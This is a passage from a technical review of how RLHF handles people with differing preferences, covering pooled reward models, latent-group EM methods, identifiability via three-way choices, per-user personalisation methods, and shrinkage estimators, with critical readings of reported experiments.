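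Oko and colleagues argue that this exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the responses people compared and the policy's initial responses. If the two distributions match, RLHF with clipped rewards has a distortion proportional to $c$, within a constant factor of the best possible. If they differ, the distortion in a typical case grows roughly as $cB$, where $B$ limits how far apart the two distributions are on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. This is compatible with the paper by Gölz and colleagues, which listed the case with matching distributions as an open question.

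Some mismatch is probably common in practice. The Arena votes in NVIDIA's training data, for example, compare responses from many companies' models.

These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them what happens in a typical population. They also concern averages over everyone, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a policy with a good guarantee for the whole population may have none for a particular group.

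### When pooling works

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks responses correctly if people's departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption describes careless mistakes reasonably well, but tastes less well. If Ana dislikes long answers, she will value every long answer less than the average person does, so her departures are not independent.

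Aouad and colleagues give a condition under which the pooled model finds the right direction even when people have lasting tastes, provided that the features are independent and normally distributed. Each person's departure from the average tastes has one part that makes those tastes stronger or weaker and another that points in other directions. The condition is that, among people who hold the average tastes equally strongly, the departures in other directions balance out. The detail and humour example fails this condition because everyone who cares more than average about detail also dislikes humour.

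That example is symmetric in a weaker sense, because for every person who departs from the average in one way, another departs in exactly the opposite way. This symmetry guarantees that, for any two responses, the one with the higher average utility wins most comparisons between them. The pooled model can still go wrong, because it has to fit one set of scores to the win rates of all pairs at once.

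Pooling also does little harm when tastes differ only slightly. Shirali and colleagues use the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is one person's difference in utility between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference. The last term is the error from ignoring heterogeneity. If the average difference is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, A wins about 72.0% of comparisons instead of 73.1%, and the fitted difference is 0.94 instead of 1. An error this small might reverse two nearly equal responses, but rarely two that differ much in average utility. In the two-type example, by contrast, the standard deviation is about 5.

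Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations, to simulate three types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model built on Llama-3-8B agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Ordinary DPO agreed on only 67.4%, even though the theory treats the two methods as equivalent.

Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people by giving a language model real people's survey answers and asking which responses each person would prefer. The pooled reward model ranked 11.6% of pairs differently from average utility. When they spread the simulated tastes about three and a half times as widely, that share rose to 18.2%. Some of these errors presumably come from fitting 2,880 features to limited data and would remain even if everyone had the same tastes.

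Real annotations can conflict for reasons other than taste. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained standard reward models on each set of pairs and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response.

| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
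|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |

The combined model lost a little accuracy on helpfulness but was far more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the model trained on harmlessness alone. In this case, developers could have recorded which instruction each annotator followed. If annotators had interpreted the same instruction differently, that difference would have been harder to record.

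### Whether to maximise average utility

All of these results assume that average utility is the right standard. Aouad and colleagues defend this standard with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society all choose rationally among gambles, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank options by the sum of people's utilities, which for a fixed population gives the same ranking as the average. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is about gambles, whereas their utilities describe definite responses.

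Shirali and colleagues offer a more practical argument. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so adding 100 to all of Ana's utilities wouldn't change her comparisons. It wouldn't change the ranking by average utility either, because every response's average would rise equally. But a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person might choose a different response, since Ana may no longer be the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities avoids this problem. Equal weights seem the natural choice, though the researchers accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and they call the decision a social and policy question.

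Average utility also doesn't reflect how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that everyone values at 2 with one that half the population values at 3 and the other half at 1. Both average 2, but many people would choose the first as fairer. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them ranks the first higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) instead uses min-max regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall. If the shortfall is the difference between what a group gets and the best it could have had, adding 100 to all of Ana's utilities doesn't change it, because both amounts rise by 100.

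Some of the pooled model's mistakes look more reasonable when judged by fairness. In the example with three summaries, the medium one gives everybody a utility of 1, while the long one gives one type of user a utility of 4 and the other two types 0. A developer who wants a policy that nobody strongly dislikes might choose the medium summary on purpose. But pooling doesn't reliably protect minorities, as the Pell Grant example shows. Gölz and colleagues describe average utility as "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population.

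Another difficulty is that the Bradley-Terry model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. Ben may pick the detailed answer every time because he follows a simple rule, and hardly mind when he gets a short one. The model would still give him large utilities, so an average would count him more heavily than someone who cares more but chooses less predictably. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so limiting their influence may have some benefit.

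The minority who value response A at −10 may be people it would seriously harm, or people who always reject it even though it would barely harm them. Linking comparisons to individuals would show how consistently each person rejects A, but not why. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the time people take to choose may give some indication of how strongly they feel.

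## Sorting users into a few hidden groups

The simplest way to use the links between comparisons is to assume that people fall into a small number of types, $K$, and that everyone of a type has the same tastes. Each type gets its own reward model. The developer doesn't know what the types are or who belongs to which, so must infer both from the comparisons. Statisticians call this a latent class model, a mixed logit in which tastes take $K$ possible values instead of following a bell curve. According to *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025), researchers fitted Bradley-Terry models to hidden groups in 1999.

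### Expectation-maximisation

If developers knew everyone's type, they could fit each reward model to the right people's comparisons. If they had the reward models, they could work out the types. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a simple version:

1. Start with $K$ different reward models.
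2. For each user and each model, multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to that user's choices. Assign the user to the model with the highest product.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the users assigned to it, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Ana chose the short answer three times, and Ben chose the detailed one three times. If one model initially gives short answers a 55% chance of winning and the other gives them 45%, Ana's choices have probability 0.166 under the first model and 0.091 under the second. She therefore joins the first model's group, and Ben joins the second's. Refitting then moves the two models' predictions much further apart, because each model is now fitted to only one person's choices.

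This version assigns every user to exactly one group, however weak the evidence. Suppose group A's model gives each of a user's choices probability 0.8 and group B's gives each of them 0.4. By Bayes' rule, if the groups are equally large, the chance that the user belongs to A after $n$ comparisons is

$$\frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n+0.4^n}.$$

| Comparisons | Chance of A if the groups are equal | Chance of A if A is 10% of users |
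|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

A user's group is hard to infer from one comparison but can be much clearer after five. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm ignores group sizes and would put this user in group A in every case, even when the chance that the user belongs there is 18%.

Chidambaram and colleagues keep the probabilities in their method, EM-DPO, which trains $K$ policies directly. For user $i$ and group $k$ they calculate

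$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the group's share of users and $P_k$ is the probability under that group's policy. They then train each policy by DPO on everybody's comparisons, with user $i$'s comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{i,k}$, and set $\eta_k$ to the average of the weights. A user with a short history therefore contributes a little to several policies.

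Hard assignment can also find groups that don't exist when each person has made only a few comparisons. Suppose everyone picks between short and detailed answers by tossing a coin. If each person makes one comparison, the algorithm can put everyone who chose a short answer in one group and everyone else in the other, and each group's model will fit perfectly. With three comparisons each, the groups will seem to choose their favourite style 75% of the time, and with ten, 62%. Testing the models on further choices by the same people would reveal the mistake, but only if those people have made enough comparisons to hold some back.

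*MiCRo* (2025) describes a variant that sorts comparisons instead of people. It treats each comparison as coming from one of $K$ hidden groups, whose weights depend on the prompt. The method needs no user identifiers, but it doesn't use the evidence in a user's history.

### From groups to policies

A developer can train a separate policy for each group and assign each user their group's policy once the user has made enough comparisons to identify that group.

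To train a single policy, the developer has to combine the groups' reward models. Averaging them, weighted by group size, gives average utility if EM found the right groups. In the earlier two-type example, this would give the true average of −2.3 instead of the pooled model's +0.05.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group. At each step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that reward. *MPO* (2025) shows that this max-min objective is a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights always set to make the average as low as possible.

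EM-DPO's companion algorithm minimises the largest regret, or shortfall from a group's own best policy. It starts with equal weights on the groups, trains briefly, measures each group's regret, and gives more weight to the groups with the most. These rules can disagree, as in this invented case with two equally large groups:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Worst-off group | Largest regret |
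|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Short | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |

Averaging selects the long response, and the other two rules select the medium one. But the max-min choice depends on the zero point of each group's scores, which can't be inferred from comparisons. Adding 100 to all of group 1's scores would change that choice to the short response. Any developer who uses Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min rule therefore needs a defensible way to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

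### Experiments with simulated and real annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried their rule on GPT-2 and film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of annotators wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. The pooled method produced positive but long text, while max-min produced text that was positive and short. This was an easy case because neither group cared about the trait the other wanted.

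The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer, for example, answers that a primary school pupil could understand or answers that only a PhD student could. Each training set mixed 30 users of one type with 30 of an opposing type. With $K$ set to the correct value of two, EM had sorted all the users correctly after four rounds.

A pooled reward model trained on the pupil and PhD types predicted 67% of the pupil type's choices and 70% of the PhD type's when the two were equally common. When one type outnumbered the other by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

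The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the original model's. The table gives each policy's win rate for the type of user it served worse.

| Types of user | Max-min | Pooled, equal numbers | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise or thorough | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

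The middle column is a fairer comparison than the lopsided pooled models, because the paper describes running EM only on equal numbers of each type. The gains there range from 1 to 6 points, smaller than the gap over the lopsided models. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is good evidence that EM can separate users with sharply different instructions, but it only weakly supports the claim that the resulting policy is better.

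Chidambaram and colleagues simulated less extreme differences with survey answers from four countries. They trained Mistral 7B on 1,500 simulated users, each of whom answered 32 questions. They generated each user's answers according to how often people in that user's country gave each answer. They tested the best policy for each country, so they assumed that users had already been matched to policies.

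| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with known countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO's average accuracy was half a point above ordinary DPO's, and even knowing everyone's country added only one point. Britain, the smallest group at 15% of users, gained the most. The researchers emphasise that EM-DPO had larger reward margins, which measure how strongly a policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. But larger margins can mean only that a policy is more confident, and here accuracy improved little. The regret algorithm did better on its own measure, reducing the largest regret of any group from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. That regret is measured against EM's groups and policies, so it can't show whether the groups were right.

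In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) clustered real annotators using comparisons of Reddit summaries, each tagged with a code for the worker who made the comparison. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B to learn a list of 16 numbers describing each of 21 workers, split the workers into two groups by the similarity of their lists, and trained a reward model for each group. On the 30% of the data used for testing, a single model trained on both groups predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

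The study concludes that clustering helps, but all three models are barely more accurate than chance. It doesn't report the pooled model's accuracy for each group, so we can't tell whether the group models do better on the same workers. The groups may not be real. The most similar pair of workers reported has a cosine similarity of 0.45, and if the lists were random, about seven of the 210 possible pairs would be at least that similar. But the study doesn't rule out hidden groups among real annotators, because a model this close to chance would probably miss them.

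### Choosing and fitting the groups

Developers have to choose $K$ themselves. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest collecting many comparisons from a small, varied set of people and using them to test several values. In their tests, accuracy showed no trend as $K$ increased, so they used reward margins, which improved little after $K=4$. That was the correct number for the four countries. They also chose four for a second dataset, although they had generated it from three artificial personalities.

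Real people may not fall into any correct number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend groups as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data. The alternative is to give each user their own parameters.

EM can also settle on a poor set of groups. Each round improves the fit to the training data or leaves it unchanged, but the final result depends on the starting point. As an extreme example, EM-DPO as written starts with $K$ identical copies of one policy. Each user then gets the same weight in every group, so exact updates would keep the copies identical. In practice, the researchers start from groups found by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and warn that EM may still get stuck. *Latent Preference Bandits* avoids EM by clustering people on their numerical ratings and then fitting a Bradley-Terry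 model to each cluster, and reports that this compares favourably with EM. However, this method requires ratings, which many preference datasets don't have.

Dividing people into groups also leaves less data for each model. In the earlier example of 40 annotators, the standard error would rise from 1.6 percentage points for the pooled estimate to 3.2 for each of four equal groups, and to 7 for a group of two annotators. The minorities that a pooled model is most likely to represent badly therefore get the least reliable group models. One remedy is for the groups' models to share most of their parameters. In the clustering algorithm from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), the models use the same learned features and differ only in how they weight those features.

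Even well-separated groups may not differ in taste. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) assumes that everyone shares one reward and uses EM to estimate each worker's reliability. It describes an earlier model as a mixture of a reward and its exact negative. People in a group that consistently reverses everyone else's choices could have opposite tastes, or they could have misread the instructions. EM would produce the same groups either way, so a developer who protects the worst-off group could end up giving weight to labeling errors.

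### Three responses instead of two

All of this assumes that the data contain enough information to identify the types, which Chidambaram and colleagues prove is not always true. They assume that each person's reward for a response is $\beta^\top\psi(x,y)$, a weighted sum of known features, and ask whether one can infer from people's choices how the weights $\beta$ are distributed across the population.

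Suppose everyone makes just one binary comparison, half the population has tastes $\beta$, and the other half has exactly the opposite tastes, $-\beta$. If $z$ is the difference in utility between two responses for someone with tastes $\beta$, the first response wins with probability

$$\tfrac12\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\sigma(-z)=\tfrac12.$$

Choices split evenly on every pair, whatever $\beta$ is, so even unlimited data can't distinguish mild opposition from strong opposition or complete indifference. This doesn't harm a developer who only wants average utility, because average tastes are zero in all these populations, but it makes training separate policies impossible.

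Opposite preferences that cancel out when people compare two responses can become visible when they choose among three. Suppose half of users value a detailed answer at +2 relative to a short one, and the other half value it at −2. If people choose their favourite from one detailed answer and two equally good short ones, the detailed answer wins 42.5% of the time under the logit formula. It wins 36.6% of the time if the values are +1 and −1, and 33.3% if users have no preference about detail. One such choice per person is therefore enough to tell these populations apart, even without recording who made each choice.

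Chidambaram and colleagues get their general result from a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. One choice per person identifies the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited people, if:

- rewards are linear in known features and people choose according to the logit formula
- people choose from at least three responses (they need only name their favourite, not rank them all)
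- the moments $m_l=\mathbb{E}\|\beta\|^l$ are finite and $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l}=\infty$, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails
- the features of every response can take any value in some open region around zero
- people's tastes are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The condition on tails is harmless, but the others are hard to meet. A language model's features can't vary freely, because only some combinations correspond to any text. Tastes will be independent of prompts if a developer assigns the prompts at random, but probably not if users write their own. The logit formula is also unreliable when two options are very similar, a problem economists have known about for decades. People who don't care about length might treat the two short answers as one option and choose the detailed answer half the time. In the example, the formula could give that rate only if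 tastes on both sides were infinitely strong.

The impossibility proof covers only people who each make a single binary comparison, although the paper's subtitle is "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences". The paper also shows that a person's own $\beta$ can be calculated from their binary comparisons if the pairs differ in enough ways, which takes at least as many pairs as features. This calculation uses the exact probability of each choice, so a developer who sees only the choices would need far more comparisons.

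They also say that no finite number of binary comparisons per person is enough to recover the distribution, which goes beyond what they prove. Their counterexample fails once each person makes two comparisons that the developer can link. Users who value detailed answers at +2 or −2 will choose the same style twice 79% of the time, compared with 61% for values of +1 or −1 and 50% if they have no preference.

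In fact, under the theorem's other assumptions, two linked binary comparisons per person identify the whole distribution, provided that the two pairs vary freely. The function $s(z)=\sigma(z)-\frac12$ satisfies $s(-z)=-s(z)$, so its expansion around zero contains only odd powers. Single choices therefore reveal the odd moments of people's tastes, such as the mean, but not the even ones, such as the variance. The average of $s(X_1^\top\beta)\,s(X_2^\top\beta)$ over people, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the feature differences in one person's two comparisons, supplies the even moments. A third response and a second linked comparison are thus two ways of getting the same missing information. (Anonymous comparisons reveal the mean here, despite the earlier impossibility results, because linear rewards let us extrapolate from nearly identical responses, where the logistic curve is almost straight.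 With real data, those choices are mostly noise.)

Two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences are also a special case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that mixtures of two Bradley-Terry models are identifiable for almost all parameter values. If these groups were split 60–40, for example, win rates would level off at 60% as the responses became more different, which would reveal the division. The result applies only to mixtures of exactly two types and, like the others, doesn't establish how much data a developer would need.

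Chidambaram and colleagues tested the third response on the three artificial personalities, two of which were exact opposites and equally common. Each simulated user made one choice between phrases.

| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
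| DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding the third option improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below the level reached when the personalities were known. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra information in each choice, since picking a favourite from three phrases gives two comparisons instead of one.

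Adding a third response is an easy change for a developer who can't keep user identifiers. It could show which types of user exist in a population, but not which type a particular customer belongs to.

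## Giving each user their own parameters

The extreme alternative to hidden groups is to train a separate reward model for each person on that person's comparisons alone. This could work if everyone made thousands of comparisons, but most people make only a few.

If a developer fits the 4,096 weights of a final layer to ten of Ana's choices, some setting of the weights will almost certainly reproduce all ten, even if she chose at random. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model has learned her preferences. Her model would also learn nothing about accuracy and relevance from other people's comparisons.

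In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each simulated user. These models predicted preferences poorly when users had answered only a few questions. The models needed about 25 times as much data from each user to match a method that shares information between users.

### Shared features, personal weights

The usual way to share information is to learn a few features from everyone's comparisons and let each user weight them differently:

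$$r_i(x,y)=w_i^\top\phi(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the response's score on feature $k$, a score shared by all users, and $w_{i,k}$ is how much user $i$ cares about that feature. Film recommendation systems have long used the same idea to predict a viewer's ratings from a few tastes.

Suppose there are two features, concision and thoroughness. Ana gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

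| Response | Concision | Thoroughness | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Detailed | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Ana's reward is higher for the short response and Ben's is higher for the detailed one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Ana picks the short response 73% of the time and Ben picks it 12% of the time.

When a new user arrives, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that user's weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns, so any local optimum is also the global one. Separate final layers for 1,000 users would contain about 4.1 million weights. Six shared features would need 24,576 weights, plus 6,000 for the users.

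Hidden groups are a special case in which each user puts all their weight on one feature. Fractional weights can also represent users who fall between groups.

Learning the features is harder, because the features and the weights are both unknown and are multiplied together. The search can settle on a poor solution, as EM can, so these methods are also heuristics in the earlier sense. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied much more between training runs that started from random values. They instead find a starting point by arranging the choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and applying a standard matrix decomposition.

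Filling in such a table requires several people to judge the same pairs. PRISM lacks this overlap because each participant held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate users and supply 50 judgements per prompt.

The learned features aren't unique. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so do many other ways of recombining the features. The features also don't come with names, so Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each one and asked it for a label. Its suggestions included "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled the traits they had given their simulated users.

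This approach assumes that a few features can describe everyone's tastes. If almost none of the training annotators cared whether an answer used idioms, the features may not capture idioms. The model then couldn't represent a new user's dislike of them, however many comparisons that user made. More features would make such gaps less likely, but each one adds a number to estimate for every user. In the PRISM test with simulated judgements, going beyond six features helped little when each user supplied 40 comparisons.

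### What each method stores

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) uses the weighted sum directly and requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, as Ana's and Ben's do. This stops a few comparisons from producing extreme weights, but no user can have a negative weight on a feature that others like, so the model needs a separate feature for the opposite taste. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses the same kind of model but allows negative weights for this reason.

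PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, also allows negative weights. It asks a new user to compare the pairs of responses whose predicted difference in reward is most uncertain. In their simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of prototype users. In one version, each prototype has an ideal point $p_k$, and a user's own ideal point is a weighted average of these, $a_i=\sum_k w_{i,k}\,p_k$. The reward falls with the squared distance between the response and the user's ideal:

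$$r_i(x,y)=-\lVert f(x,y)-f(a_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is a shared function that places similar responses close together.

Suppose only length matters, and one prototype has an ideal length of 100 words and the other 500. A user who is three quarters the first prototype and one quarter the second has an ideal length of 200 words, and so prefers a 200-word answer to one of 100 or 300. A single weight on length couldn't express this preference, because it would make longer answers always better or always worse. But PAL can't describe a user whose ideal is 50 words or 800, because every mixture of the two prototypes falls between 100 and 500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their second version makes each prototype a function of the prompt, and Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the weighted sum.

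Variational preference learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, doesn't fit any weights when a new user arrives. A neural network called an encoder takes the user's past comparisons and produces a bell curve, $q$, over possible user vectors $z$. The reward model then takes a vector drawn from this curve as an extra input. Training maximises

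$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice}\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \text{comparisons})\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts the user's choices. The second keeps each user's curve close to a common starting distribution $p$ unless the comparisons support moving away from it.

Adding a user takes only one pass through the encoder, but the encoder may make poor use of a long history. Shenfeld and colleagues used variational preference learning and PReF to produce responses for simulated users and measured how often these beat the original model's. After five, ten and twenty answers from the user, the win rates were 78%, 80% and 80% with variational preference learning, and 77%, 83% and 85% with PReF.

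Two later methods take more account of uncertainty in the user's vector. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reduces the vector's influence on the reward when the evidence about the user is weak. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder with shared features and gives more weight to the comparisons that seem most informative about a user.

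P-RLHF, which Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proposed, stores a prefix for each user. This is a learned vector that the developer places in front of the text, as if it were an extra word. In the simplest version, it is the sum of a generic vector and a personal offset. A newcomer gets the generic vector alone. For a comparison by user $u$, the loss has two parts:

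$$-\alpha\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,u)-r(x,y_l,u)\big)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,u_0)-r(x,y_l,u_0)\big).$$

The first term of the loss uses the person's own prefix, and the second treats the same comparison as if it came from an unknown user, $u_0$, which trains the generic vector on everybody's choices. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Li and colleagues also give a DPO version, which replaces the rewards with DPO's log-ratios and so trains a personalised policy directly.

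### Results with simulated and real users

The table shows how often each method and a pooled model predicted choices correctly in the method's main experiments. PReF's main test with people measured something else, so it comes later.

| Method | Users | Pooled | User-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 2,000 simulated users | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| LoRe | 40 real annotators of Reddit summaries | 60.0% | 65.6% |
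| LoRe | 1,286 real PRISM participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| PAL | Simulated users who like long or short summaries | 58.9% | 92.8% |
| Variational preference learning | Two simulated types, who value helpfulness or honesty | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| P-RLHF | Ten real annotators of Reddit summaries | 60.3% | 61.7% |

The largest gains come from simulated users to whom researchers gave very different tastes. In the PAL experiment, the summaries were real, but the simulated majority always preferred the longer one and the minority the shorter. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which their two types of user agreed, so a pooled model could hardly do better than guessing. The tests still show that these methods can find large differences quickly. PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices after ten comparisons from each.

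LoRe has the best results with real people, but its lead over the pooled model on the Reddit summaries fell from 5.6 points to 2.8 when each training annotator supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. Part of the original gap may therefore be due to how little data the pooled model had.

The PRISM result is more surprising because LoRe had fewer than four comparisons from each participant on average and still did equally well on people inside and outside the training data. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different language model and got 60.0% for LoRe and 60.1% for the pooled model. Their own method reached 61.8%.

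The P-RLHF experiment had far more data, with over 2,300 comparisons per annotator on average. The personal prefixes raised accuracy by 1.45 points, but accuracy rose by the same amount on annotators outside the training data, for whom the model used only the generic prefix. The improvement may therefore have little to do with knowing who made each comparison. Li and colleagues attribute the gain on new annotators to a better generic user. That is possible, but the two-part loss might also have improved training in some other way. When they set $\alpha$ to 1 and trained only on the personal part of the loss, accuracy fell to 58.6%, below the pooled model's.

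PAL was also about 2.5 points more accurate than the previous best model at predicting real people's choices between pictures. However, Chen and colleagues report that it could beat earlier models even with a single prototype, which treats everyone as having the same tastes. They suspect that the strict instructions given to annotators for such datasets remove many of the differences between people.

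Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to estimate their weights. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons between GPT-4o's default response and a version adapted to their weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

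This is good evidence that people liked the adapted responses, but weaker evidence for modelling individuals, because the volunteers never saw responses adapted to someone else's weights or to the average user's. Most of them may have liked the same changes.

Another PReF experiment is relevant to the argument that users can state their wishes in the prompt. PRISM's participants had written instructions for how a model should behave towards them. Responses that followed these instructions beat the default 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five answers from each user. But language models judged the responses, and their judgments may not have reflected the participants' reasons for writing the instructions.

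### Shrinking towards the average

A user with five comparisons has given some evidence about their tastes, but not enough to trust on its own. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the population mean:

$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{own data}+(1-w)\times\text{population mean}.$$

The best weight depends on how much people differ and how noisy the person's own data are. Suppose we want to know a user's difference in utility between short and detailed answers. We can estimate it from the log-odds of the share of short answers they chose. If that share is $p$ and the user made $n$ comparisons, the estimate has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$, which is $4/n$ when the two answers are equally popular. The best weight is then

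$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+4/n},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true difference in utility from person to person. (Saravanan and colleagues' $\tau$ measured a similar variance on the scale of choices instead of utilities.)

If $\tau^2=0.25$ and the population is indifferent on average, about two thirds of people choose the short answer between 38% and 62% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the last column below gives the prediction for someone who has chosen the short answer in 60% of their comparisons.

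| Comparisons | Weight on own data | Predicted rate of choosing the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.86 | 59% |

With five comparisons, the prediction stays close to the population's 50%. If people differed more, with $\tau^2=1$, five comparisons would get a weight of 0.56, the same as twenty comparisons get here. It makes sense to rely on an individual's data sooner when the population is more divided.

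The formula fails if someone always chooses the short answer, because the log-odds are then infinite. A mixed logit avoids this by using the probabilities of the choices themselves. Revelt and Train's two-stage method for electricity customers used the same logic as shrinkage. This approach is called empirical Bayes if the researcher treats the population estimates as exact. Hierarchical Bayes also allows for uncertainty about the population's mean and variance, which matters most when the data cover few people.

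Several of the methods above use shrinkage. In variational preference learning, the KL term pulls users towards a common distribution. PReF penalises large weights, which shrinks every user's weights towards zero. A new user with no comparisons therefore gets weights of zero, and the model scores all responses equally. Shrinking towards the average user's weights would give new users a more useful starting point.

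Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to a finished reward model without retraining it. The method is for data in which people rate responses on a numerical scale, which they may use very differently. One person might give almost everything between 60 and 80, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj therefore predicts rater $j$'s score as

$$s=a_j\,r(x,y)+b_j+\text{error},$$

with a personal slope $a_j$ and offset $b_j$. The method estimates both from the rater's own data and then shrinks them towards the population's values.

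Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants, who each had between 6 and 144 ratings. The root-mean-square error in predicting held-out ratings was 25.5 points out of 100 with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with a separate slope and offset for each person, and 23.3 after shrinkage, a total reduction of 8.58%. Most of the improvement came from fitting people separately, but these participants had more data than a new user would. The benefit of shrinkage was clearer with fewer ratings. Shrunk estimates beat the shared ones from five ratings per person, while unshrunk estimates needed twenty to match them. With three ratings, the shrunk estimates were also worse than the shared ones.

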